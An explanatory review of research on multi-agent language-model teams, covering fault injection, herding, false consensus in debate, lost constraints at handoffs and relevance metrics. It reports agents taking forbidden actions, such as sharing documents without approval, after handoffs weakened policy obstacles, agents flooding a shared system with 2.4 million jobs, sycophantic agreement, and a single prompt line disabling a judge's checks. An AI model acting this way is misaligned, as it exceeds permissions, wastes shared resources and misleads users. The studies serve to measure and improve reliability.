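Repairing one agent is sometimes enough to recover most of a team's lost accuracy. When Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, accuracy fell from about 32% to 17%. They then used a model of how errors spread through the team to choose one agent, and restoring that agent's original instructions raised accuracy back to 31%.

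*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studied Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member may send any message, including different false messages to different recipients. It found that teams of language-model agents were more reliable than teams of traditional agents across various topologies. This is some reason to prefer language-model teams to traditional ones, but not to prefer a team to a single model.

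### When obedience prevents recovery

The checks described so far work only if the checking agent is willing to disagree. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent's instructions discourage disagreement. This was one of 15 types of fault they injected, using three methods.

| Method of injection | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Changing prompts | Ambiguous role; blind trust in another agent; contradictory request; vague request |
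| Rewriting an agent's responses or memory | Unworkable plan; missing key information; false facts; wrong tool; wrong value passed to a tool; badly formatted tool call; lost memory; overly compressed context |
| Rerouting messages | Messages returned to their sender; floods of duplicates; messages sent to unrelated agents |

The study applied the faults to MetaGPT on programming problems, Table-Critic on questions about tables, and Camel on simulated online shopping, skipping faults that a system's design ruled out. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. The robustness score is based on the tasks a system solved without a fault, and is the share of those tasks that it still solved with one.

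Rerouted messages did little harm. MetaGPT kept a score above 93% because ordinary code filtered out duplicates and loops before they reached an agent. Unworkable plans did more damage. MetaGPT, which works through a fixed sequence of roles, scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic stayed above 89%. Table-Critic has a judge that examines each answer and sends any in which it finds a mistake to other agents for criticism and revision. The comparison is only suggestive, because each system did a different kind of task.

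Faults in the user's request were among the worst. With these faults, MetaGPT scored at most 14%, and Table-Critic scored between 17% and 41%. Like the misspelled mathematics questions, these faults reach every agent. Some may also have removed information that no agent could recover. For example, if a request to sort by revenue becomes a request to organize the data appropriately, the system can only guess what the user wanted, unless it can ask.

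In the blind-trust test on Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the judge to accept the answering agent's work without checking it, then inserted errors into that work. The system scored 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and only 6.3% with GPT-5. The DeepSeek-V3 judge often ignored the instruction and challenged the errors, whereas the GPT-5 judge nearly always obeyed, which kept criticism and revision from starting.

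This doesn't make a less obedient model safer in general, because a judge that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one. The comparison also involves only two models in one system. The stronger model recovered more often from other faults. For example, when MetaGPT's agents received false facts, the system scored 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. The test does show that a single sentence in a prompt can switch off a check. In the merger team, ordinary code could send every debt figure to a checking step so that no agent's instructions could cancel the step, though a checking agent could still approve a wrong figure.

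Jia and colleagues recommend that agents follow instructions conditionally and stop when an instruction conflicts with other evidence. Doing so would also help against attacks, since hostile content can spread between agents, as work reviewed in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) has shown.

### Heavy workloads

A system can also fail because it has too much to do, even when every input is clean and every agent works. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, with batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks. The tasks were finding medical abstracts, extracting details from hospital discharge notes and calculating drug doses. A single agent received the whole batch and all the tools. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate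 worker with one tool and then merged the answers.

| System | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team, average of four models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Single agent, average of four models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Team, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |

The difference in token use was even larger. As the workload grew 16-fold, the GPT-4.1-mini team's token use also grew about 16-fold, from 3,700 to 60,000, while the single agent's grew 156-fold, from 25,000 to 3.9 million. An agent with one continuous history has to reread that history at every step. If each task adds the same number of steps and the same amount of text, total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. The team took three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but only about a third as long for 80.

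These results are good evidence that separate contexts help, but not that cooperation does. The workers never conferred or used each other's answers. Apart from their short contexts, their main advantage was that the orchestrator had already chosen the right tool. Klang and colleagues did not test a single agent that takes the tasks one at a time and clears its context after each. Such an agent would read nearly the same text as a worker in the team and, as with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, could probably do as well as the team. Klang and colleagues likewise attribute the results to dividing up the tasks, which keeps irrelevant material out of each context.

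The team's own decline in accuracy, from 90.6% to 65.3%, supports the same conclusion. A worker handles one task whether the batch contains five or 80, so its accuracy should not depend on batch size. The orchestrator, however, has to read a longer list and merge more answers as the batch grows. It is therefore a plausible source of the decline, although the averages don't separate its errors from the workers'. If it is the source, ordinary code that assigned the tasks and collected the answers might do better than an orchestrating agent.

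Formatting problems may have caused part of the single agent's collapse. Many large single-agent batches with the two open models, Llama 2 70B and Qwen 3 8B, failed early and returned no valid output. Such failures cannot easily explain the GPT-4.1-mini results, because the study reports none for that model.

The title of Mount Sinai's announcement, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, is much broader than the experiment. Every task had one exact answer, and none required a diagnosis or other clinical judgment.

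A user who wants to screen 80 possible acquisitions should give each company a fresh context, whether or not the system counts as a team. The study applies less well to writing one long merger report, because the parts depend on one another and a fresh context also removes findings that the next part may need.

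## Whether agreement between agents is evidence

The workers in the Mount Sinai study never saw one another's answers. In many teams the agents do see them, and the user receives a conclusion that every agent supports. Suppose five agents in the merger team report that the largest customer can leave after a change of ownership. The user has reason to be more confident than if only one agent had reported it, but how much more depends on how the five came to agree.

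### How much each vote adds

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard rule for combining votes. For a yes-or-no question it amounts to

odds of yes after the votes = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₘ,

where *L*ⱼ is the probability of agent *j*'s vote if the true answer is yes, divided by its probability if the true answer is no. The rule requires votes to be independent given the truth. Someone who already knew the right answer would learn nothing about one agent's vote from seeing another's.

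If the odds start even and each agent is right 80% of the time, each independent yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so five yes votes bring them to 1,024 to 1. But if one agent read the clause and the other four copied its answer, the odds are only 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that yes is correct. Nine independent agents who split five to four in favor of yes would provide exactly as much evidence as that unanimous panel, because opposing votes cancel.

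*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after an attack in which one party poses as many, distinguishes between the number of agents, reports and independent sources of evidence. Only new evidence should raise confidence. If the filings agent takes the company's debt from the annual report, and the news agent takes it from an article that quotes the annual report, the merger team has two reports but only one source. Copying can be hard to spot. Comparing the wording of reports doesn't help much, since agents can present the same evidence in different words, and independent evidence can lead to nearly identical reports.

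### Agreement without discussion

Agents that answer separately can't copy one another, but they may still share errors, as the earlier comparisons of models showed. Anthropic gives examples of how similar the choices of agents running on the same model can be. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

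If 18 people separately chose the same unusual name, one would suspect that something in their instructions had suggested it. Copies of one model can make the same choice because they share the same habits, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of anything outside the model. These habits can also do damage. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system of limited capacity with automated requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude.

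*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) states the problem mathematically. If the agents' answers depend on the truth only through a representation they all share, no calculation from the answers can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. For example, if every agent misunderstands the legal phrase "change of control" in the same way, the user sees the same unanimous vote as if they had all understood it.

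Reid and colleagues call agreement on an incorrect conclusion "false consensus" and trace it to two causes. Agents may have the same model, training or instructions, which is a structural cause, or they may move toward what the others appear to believe, which is a dynamic one.

### Why debate may not help on average

Choi and colleagues, whose experiments found that most of debate's benefit came from the opening vote, also developed a theory to explain this. Their model represents an agent's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight, and each answer it then receives increases the weight of that answer.

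Choi and colleagues prove that, in their model of debate, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. Debate in the model therefore doesn't raise expected correctness, however many rounds it lasts. For example, suppose five agents each put a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. After they answer, every agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each of the five agents that gave it. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which changes the weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. Four right answers would raise the figure to 67%, and two would lower it to 53%.

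Voting does raise accuracy. In the example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before any debate. After one round of debate, this falls slightly to 67.5%, because an unlucky round makes all five agents less accurate at once.

The theory depends on agents counting answers without judging the reasons for them. If agents can recognize a better argument, they should switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones. Choi and colleagues accept this, and found that debate worked better when they biased the updates toward correction.

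There is some evidence that agents recognize better arguments. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied over 10,000 communities of agents that repeatedly exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication raised collective accuracy, and the fitted model suggests that agents with the correct answer influenced others most. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved opinions to the political right. Agents also grew more convinced as they interacted, so their certainty was not in itself a sign that they were approaching the truth.

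### A threshold for debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows the pull toward right and wrong answers to differ. Let *p* be the average accuracy of the agents, *a* the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that is wrong, and *b* the chance that it misleads one that is right. After one round, average accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

Accuracy rises if the agents corrected outnumber those misled, and falls if they don't. The two numbers are equal at

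*p*\* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (*b* = 0.1), the threshold is 75% accuracy. In a team that starts at 85%, discussion corrects 4.5% of all answers and spoils 8.5%, so accuracy falls to 81%. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66%. Each further round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%, so after three rounds the strong team is at about 77% and the weak one at 72%. Discussion spoils more answers in good teams because they have more right answers to begin with. If discussion never misled anyone, *b* would be zero and the threshold would be 100%.

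This formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is unrealistic because an agent should find it harder to resist four opponents than one. At the opposite extreme, agents simply copy a randomly chosen peer some of the time. The chance of being corrected is then proportional to *p* and the chance of being misled to 1 − *p*, so gains and losses cancel at every level of accuracy. This reproduces the result of Choi and colleagues.

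Even a team below the threshold may gain nothing over a vote. If the members of the team that rose from 60% to 66% now all gave the same answer, they would be right 66% of the time, while five independent agents at 60% would have reached 68% by majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when agents imitate one another, the accuracy of their vote falls toward that of a single answer.

### Unanimous and wrong

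The controlled PACE test on MMLU-Pro shows that discussion can make agreement between agents weaker evidence that an answer is right. Debate and voting had similar accuracy, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that all five agents agreed on a wrong answer after debate on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Nearly two in five of the debate's wrong answers were unanimous, compared with roughly one in twenty for a vote over five samples. Calibration error, which measures the average gap between how confident a system appears and how often it is right, was 27 percentage points for debate and 8 for independent samples.

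A user who skips checking whenever all the agents agree would therefore miss many more errors after a debate. However, a stronger model might resist pressure better.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found in *The Cost of Consensus* that copies of one model amplified errors when they debated, and often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single isolated model. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy.

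In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents running on nine models made private judgments and then saw ambiguous public comments, with no votes or majority label. The comments could lead them to abandon correct judgments for what they wrongly took to be the group's view. Revealing the recorded private judgments often corrected this, even though nobody told the agents the right answer. This is a good reason to record each agent's answer before any discussion. The merger team's user could then see whether five agents reached the same conclusion separately or one persuaded the other four.

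VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (November 2026) reports that researchers at Outshift staged debates among five agents, and 75% ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. Outshift, which belongs to the technology vendor Cisco, sponsored the article, which also promotes its tools for detecting and preventing such failures.

The article omits the models, the tasks, the number of debates and the agents' accuracy before they talked. If most agents started out wrong, the questions may explain the result better than the debates do. The 75% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of how often teams fail. Outshift's head, Vijoy Pandey, makes a more useful point, that agents that give in early use fewer tokens. A company that monitors only delays, software errors and spending could mistake a false consensus for efficiency.

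### Herds without conversation

Agents can influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one condition, agents had no information about others. In the weak-influence condition, they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. In the strong-influence condition, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

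The researchers tested 13 models and ran each influence condition in eight separate worlds of 720 agents, all starting with zero recommendations. Different songs became popular in different worlds. If the recommendation counts merely helped agents find good songs, similar songs should have become popular in every world. Under strong influence, for all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did.

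Hashemi and colleagues measured herding with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one distribution of choices moves away from another. The models' average divergence from independent choices was about nine times that of the human participants under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence. Human herds also tended to correct themselves more as choices accumulated. Models designed to reason at length herded less than other models, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

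The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Songs also have no correct ranking. But the experiment shows how a small early lead can grow into apparent agreement, partly because agents never evaluate options they don't select. A merger team that screens 80 companies could have the same problem if each agent examines only the companies that earlier agents recommended.

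ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a simpler test, in which one agent at a time saw the others' choices and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, but most models tended to adopt the more popular option. More capable models could keep groups of 1,000 or more in agreement. Following the majority can be sensible when the choice is arbitrary, as with which side of the road to drive on, so this result may not conflict with the finding that stronger models herd less.

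Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between agents can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences. These effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so results from a test of five agents may not hold for fifty.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that if each agent takes in only a few of the others' messages, the effective number of independent opinions stays limited however large the population. In theory, agents that take in many messages can pool their knowledge, but only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections. A team with an orchestrator doesn't meet the second condition, because the orchestrator has more connections than any worker.

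### Facts that only one agent holds

Discussion should be most valuable when agents have different information. Psychologists test this in human groups with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares support a wrong choice, while the facts split among members support the right one. In the merger case, every agent might have information that the target's sales are growing, but only the filings agent has read that the largest customer can leave, and only the news agent has read that this customer is talking to a rival. Each agent alone might favor the deal, but their combined information makes a strong case against it.

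Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, running 400 episodes with each model. The agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority, meaning at least three votes, about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100%. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well as chance, or worse.

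One agent with all the facts could easily judge the options, so the low scores don't mean the agents lacked that ability. As in human groups, agents may fail to volunteer what only they know, or may stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

The PACE split-evidence test shows this failure in more detail. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, choose among four candidates. Each agent received four shared criteria, which favored a decoy, and two of six further criteria, which favored the right candidate.

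| Method | Right candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Placebo debate, with messages from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote over 5 separate answers | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

Voting did worst because most agents saw evidence that favored the decoy, and more votes only made the wrong majority more certain. Debate did better than a 30-answer vote that used nearly the same number of tokens, but worse than a random choice or a placebo debate, in which agents received messages about unrelated questions. The agents disclosed all of their private criteria in only 6% of the tasks. When an agent and its four peers all favored the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time in a placebo debate. Real discussion seems to have kept agents on the wrong answer by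 confirming what they already believed. The comparison is imperfect because the placebo debates used 48% more tokens.

A designer's obvious remedy is to put all the facts in one context whenever they fit. Where they don't fit, or where an agent may not share its documents, the orchestrator could ask each agent for the facts that no other agent has before asking any of them for a recommendation. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) provides some support for this, reporting that across 1,872 runs, groups that shared explanations tended to make more accurate decisions. In one task, the agents' combined answer was accurate even though they still disagreed, so pressing them to reach consensus would not necessarily have improved it.

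More private evidence can also create new disagreements. In the "Flag Game", each agent sees one part of a hidden flag, and the group has to identify the country. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a case in which 16 agents found the right answer but 64 split between two, because the extra views supported both. This is a single example, chosen as representative.

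### A source that lies

In a hidden-profile task, agents should listen to the one member with unusual information, but in other situations that member is wrong or lying. Anthropic tested the lying case with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and depended entirely on four scripted scouts for information. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

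As the dishonest scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better on a scale from a policy that trusted every report to one that identified the liar as soon as the evidence allowed.

Anthropic points out that simply making agents more skeptical, or more trusting, would improve results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other. Yet Mythos 5 did best on both, which suggests that agents can learn to weigh a claim by its evidence and its source's record instead of by how many others share it. The lying-scout test was easier in one respect, because the listener could check overlapping reports against each other. If only the filings agent can see the contract, the rest of the merger team cannot tell a decisive fact from an invented one.

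### When discussion helps

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can raise accuracy when agents hold different evidence, have access to an outside check, or run on models that make different errors. A team can still fail to use these advantages, as with the undisclosed criteria.

Private evidence may also be useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. All three together can work out the answer, but any two can only guess. A team that drops one agent's report because it seems uninformative would therefore do no better than chance.

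An outside check helps by blocking bad changes of mind while allowing good ones. Take the earlier team with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, and suppose a test accepts 90% of changes to a right answer but only 20% of changes to a wrong one. The chance of correction becomes 0.27 and the chance of being misled becomes 0.02, which raises the threshold from 75% to 93%. A team at 85% now rises to about 87% after one round instead of falling to 81%. Its accuracy would still rise with a weaker test, as long as the test accepted fewer than about 48% of the changes to a wrong answer. For the merger team, ordinary code could confirm that a quoted clause appears in the contract before any agent changes its answer because of it.

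Some current agents perform such checks without a separate verifier. *The Troy Moment* (2026) examined groups of coding agents that shared a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis of a problem, the others typically inspected the relevant code or test before they endorsed it or changed course. In one group of models from different developers, two agents each verified a contradiction that a third had found. Agreement of this kind is much stronger evidence than a vote, because each agent has checked the source itself. However, the study included no planted false claims from peers, so it doesn't show how often these checks would catch one.

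Agents that make different errors can better challenge one another, and may avoid settling on a shared bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that debate could amplify small biases of individual models into a biased consensus, and that mixing different agents weakened the effect. But in an exploratory PACE test, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B improved the vote by only 0.3 percentage points, even though it made errors noticeably less correlated. If neither model understands the customer clause, their disagreement can alert the user to a problem, but someone still has to read the contract.

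## Relevance to what the user asked

The fourth premise of the case for teams is that the user's request is passed on intact at each handoff. If that premise fails, a team asked about a merger can get every fact right and still return a history of the target company that never discusses the merger.

Relevance is easy to confuse with correctness, completeness and coherence. A report can address the user's request and still recommend against the merger because of a wrong debt figure. It can also cover the finances but ignore regulation, or assume in the filings section that the deal closes this year and in the operations section that it closes next year. To be fully relevant, a report must also address any conditions in the request. For example, when a user wants the deal only if the company keeps its largest customer, the report must discuss that customer.

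### Measuring relevance

The most direct way to measure relevance is to ask people, though they don't always agree. In *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), two annotators compared pairs of answers and agreed about 90% of the time on relevance and about 95% of the time on faithfulness to the sources. Human rating is also slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge or calculate a score automatically.

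Ragas (often written RAGAS) is a widely used set of such scores for systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. To measure relevance, a language model reads only the answer and generates *n* questions that it might be answering. Another model converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between the user's question *q* and the generated questions *q*ᵢ:

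AR = (1/*n*) Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ).

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A history of the company should score low for a question about a merger, because it would lead to questions such as "When did the company begin?", which are far from the original question.

An answer that only repeats the question can score highly on this formula. Suppose the merger report says only, "This report considers whether your firm should merge with the company, given that the deal makes sense only if its largest customer stays." A model could reconstruct the user's question almost perfectly from that sentence, so the score would be close to 1, although the report recommends nothing. A short, useful answer such as "No, the customer can leave" might score lower because it contains fewer of the question's words. The score also deliberately excludes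 factual accuracy, so a confident "yes" and a confident "no" can score the same.

When Es and colleagues tested the score, it picked the same answer as the annotators in 78% of pairs. A model that marked each answer from 0 to 10 matched them in 52%, and one that chose directly between the two matched them in 40%, worse than chance. But the less relevant answer in each pair came from a model told to answer incompletely, so the test shows that the score can detect incomplete answers but doesn't show whether it can detect answers to a different question. The models used as judges were also from 2023, and current ones are probably much better. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) criticizes the relevance score as unreliable, partly because it uses cosine similarity.

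Scores for other qualities can't replace a relevance score. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system with no documents scored 0.978 for faithfulness, higher than any system with documents, because there was nothing for its answers to contradict. A good overall impression can also mislead. In *MiroEval* (2026), a test of AI research systems, Kimi-K2.5 had one of the highest scores for the quality of its written reports and one of the lowest for factual accuracy. When the user has stated conditions, it is safer to list them and check the report against each one.

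### Why a team might stay closer to the request

Supporters expect teams to improve relevance in three ways. A specialist agent may identify the issue behind a question, as when a legal agent finds that a question about a customer depends on a change-of-ownership clause. An agent with a short context has less material to distract it from its instructions. A separate checker can reread the request before the user sees the report.

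Some evidence suggests that models follow instructions less reliably in long contexts. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 20% at the 25th, though it always included an incident number as instructed. However, the title overstates the pattern, since compliance with several other prohibitions stayed almost perfect.

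*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models mathematically when handing work to an agent with a fresh context improves accuracy. Each handoff loses some information, but the new agent works more accurately for a while because its context is short. Suppose a handoff loses 2 units of accuracy. The fresh agent gains 1 unit on its first step, and the gain shrinks by 20% with each further step as its context fills. Handing over after every step lowers accuracy overall, because each handoff loses 2 units and gains only 1. Handing over every three steps raises it, because the gains add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 units. The total gain can never exceed 5 units, so a handoff that loses more than that is never worthwhile. The model covers accuracy in general, but the same trade-off should apply to keeping track of a request.

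### How handoffs lose the request

The argument against teams is that each handoff restates the request. The inequality that Tran and Kiela use implies that a restatement can't contain more information about the user's wishes than the material it is based on. Unstated constraints are especially easy to lose. If the user mentioned earlier that the firm's lenders are nervous, the agent in that conversation can infer that a debt-financed deal would be unwelcome, but a filings agent instructed to "assess the company's finances" can't.

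To illustrate the problem, Cognition's essay describes a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The subagent assigned the background produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the subagent assigned the bird produces one that moves nothing like the bird in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine them.

Cognition argues that giving both subagents the original request is not enough, because real requests usually develop over several messages and the orchestrator may have learned things from its tools that affected how it divided the work. It therefore recommends sharing full traces. Even then, two subagents working at the same time may choose clashing visual styles. Cognition admits that the example may seem contrived, and its essay contains no measurements.

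In 2026, Yan reported that models had become better at selecting context for collaborators, but communication still took dedicated work. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew, and wrongly assumed their subagents could see what they saw. By default, subagents did not send back messages for the rest of the team.

Experiments confirm that handoffs can lose requirements even when nobody is attacking the system. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several from 2026. In one, summaries kept facts but dropped the limits on how agents could use them, and a structured data format did not reliably do better than free text. Another, *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), gave agents cases governed by a bank's policy manual. The team's coordinator saw only its subagents' written reports. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the loss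 of policy-relevant facts rose from 0% in a single-agent loop to 85% in the team. That figure comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to current leading models.

A requirement can also remain in the text but no longer be presented as mandatory. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a reviewing agent had correctly found an obstacle, such as missing approval to share a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff for another agent, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the model mentioned the approval in the handoff but called it a formality, and the next agent requested the forbidden action.

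When the handoff stated the obstacle directly, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97% of handoffs no longer presented the obstacle as binding, and agents took the forbidden action in 32% of cases. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened the obstacle less often (77%) but led to forbidden actions more often (61%). The researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement, and the receiving agent had instructions not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary teams fail.

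Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by restoring the full description of the obstacle, which reduced forbidden actions from 85% to zero. Telling the receiving agent to check for authorization reduced them to under 2%, but the handoffs were still damaged, and a tester who looked only at the final action would have missed the damage. In the merger case, "only if the company keeps its largest customer" could become "customer retention is worth monitoring", and the next agent might treat it as a minor risk.

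### Returning to the original request

Since restating the request causes the loss, an agent can reread the user's own words before it acts. *MasDrift* (2026) tested teams on 600 harmless tasks and found that they most often lost the user's constraint at the first handoff. Checking each high-impact action against the original request preserved the constraint with little effect on how many tasks the teams completed.

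A reviewer needs the user's request to judge relevance, but doesn't always have it. Yan says that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, even in code from Cognition's own agent. But without the user's instructions, it may recommend work the user did not want. The coding agent, which has those instructions, therefore has to compare the reviewer's findings with them.

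Sharing the full history is not always better than sharing a summary. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied tasks in which one model took over from another partway through. Removing the earlier model's history improved results when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, and worsened them when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. This qualifies Cognition's advice to share full traces. A complete record also contains earlier mistakes, which the new agent may follow.

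### Problem drift in debates

Agents can move away from the problem even when they can all see it. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this "problem drift". They measure it by scoring the team's answer after every round of debate. If *M*ᵣ is the score after round *r*, the change in that round is

FOCUSᵣ = *M*ᵣ − *M*ᵣ₋₁.

A debate has drifted if these changes add up to less than zero over several rounds. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so this means the answer is worse than it was at the start of those rounds.

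In the main experiment, three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B debated for seven rounds, each with a different expert role. Between 75% and 89% of debates on summarizing, paraphrasing and translation drifted at some point, compared with roughly 7% to 16% on reasoning and knowledge questions and 21% on a test of following instructions. Drifting debates recovered least often in translation (9%) and most often on ethics questions (45%).

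The high drift rates for writing tasks are less alarming than the same rates would be for multiple-choice questions. Writing tasks have continuous scores, so a slight change of wording can count as drift, while drift on a multiple-choice question means that the team abandoned a right answer.

The measure also tracks the quality of answers, not their relevance. Eight people examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates to find out what had gone wrong. The most common problem was lack of progress, in 60 cases. In 35 cases, about a fifth, they found that agents had gone off topic or failed to follow instructions. Becker and colleagues suggest that the expert roles may be partly responsible, because agents sometimes put the preferences of their role above the task. This is a reason to doubt that specialists always improve relevance.

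The attempted remedies had limited success. A model that judged whether a debate had drifted caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. The other remedy was an agent that gave the debaters feedback. Becker and colleagues report that it prevented 31% of drift, a figure their conclusion links to weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, it reduced drift by 19%, from 49 to about 40 of 373 debates. Generating the bad round again reduced drift more, by 27%. Both of these tests used the correct answers to decide when to intervene, which a real user couldn't do.

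Stopping early would prevent much of the drift, since agents first agreed within two rounds in 99% of debates. But it would also lose the improvements that longer debate brought in 4% to 38% of cases, depending on the task. The study did not test whether a single agent that revised its answer seven times would drift as much.

### Single models lose the thread too

A single model has the whole conversation in its context but doesn't always use that context well. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers "three hours" before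 it learns about the melting may stay too close to that answer afterwards.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces. The table shows results for two models on four of the tasks, including results with two possible remedies.

| How the user gives the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
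| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Rewording the request as a list lowered performance only slightly, so most of the loss came from spreading it over several messages. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, relied on their own earlier answers and gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled, while its performance in good runs fell by only 16%.

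Newer models have the same weakness, but its severity varies widely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original test. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that could retrieve documents and found an average loss of 11.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma 4 31B only 0.7. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use old evidence as a conversation changed and found that GPT-5 was almost completely stable.

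Handa and Azad's results also matter for teams because an orchestrator often rewords a question before a subagent searches for the answer. Turning the question into a list of clues lowered a keyword-based search method's score by about 12 points, even when all the clues were in one message. Scores fell only 1 to 3 points for methods that first extracted names and key terms.

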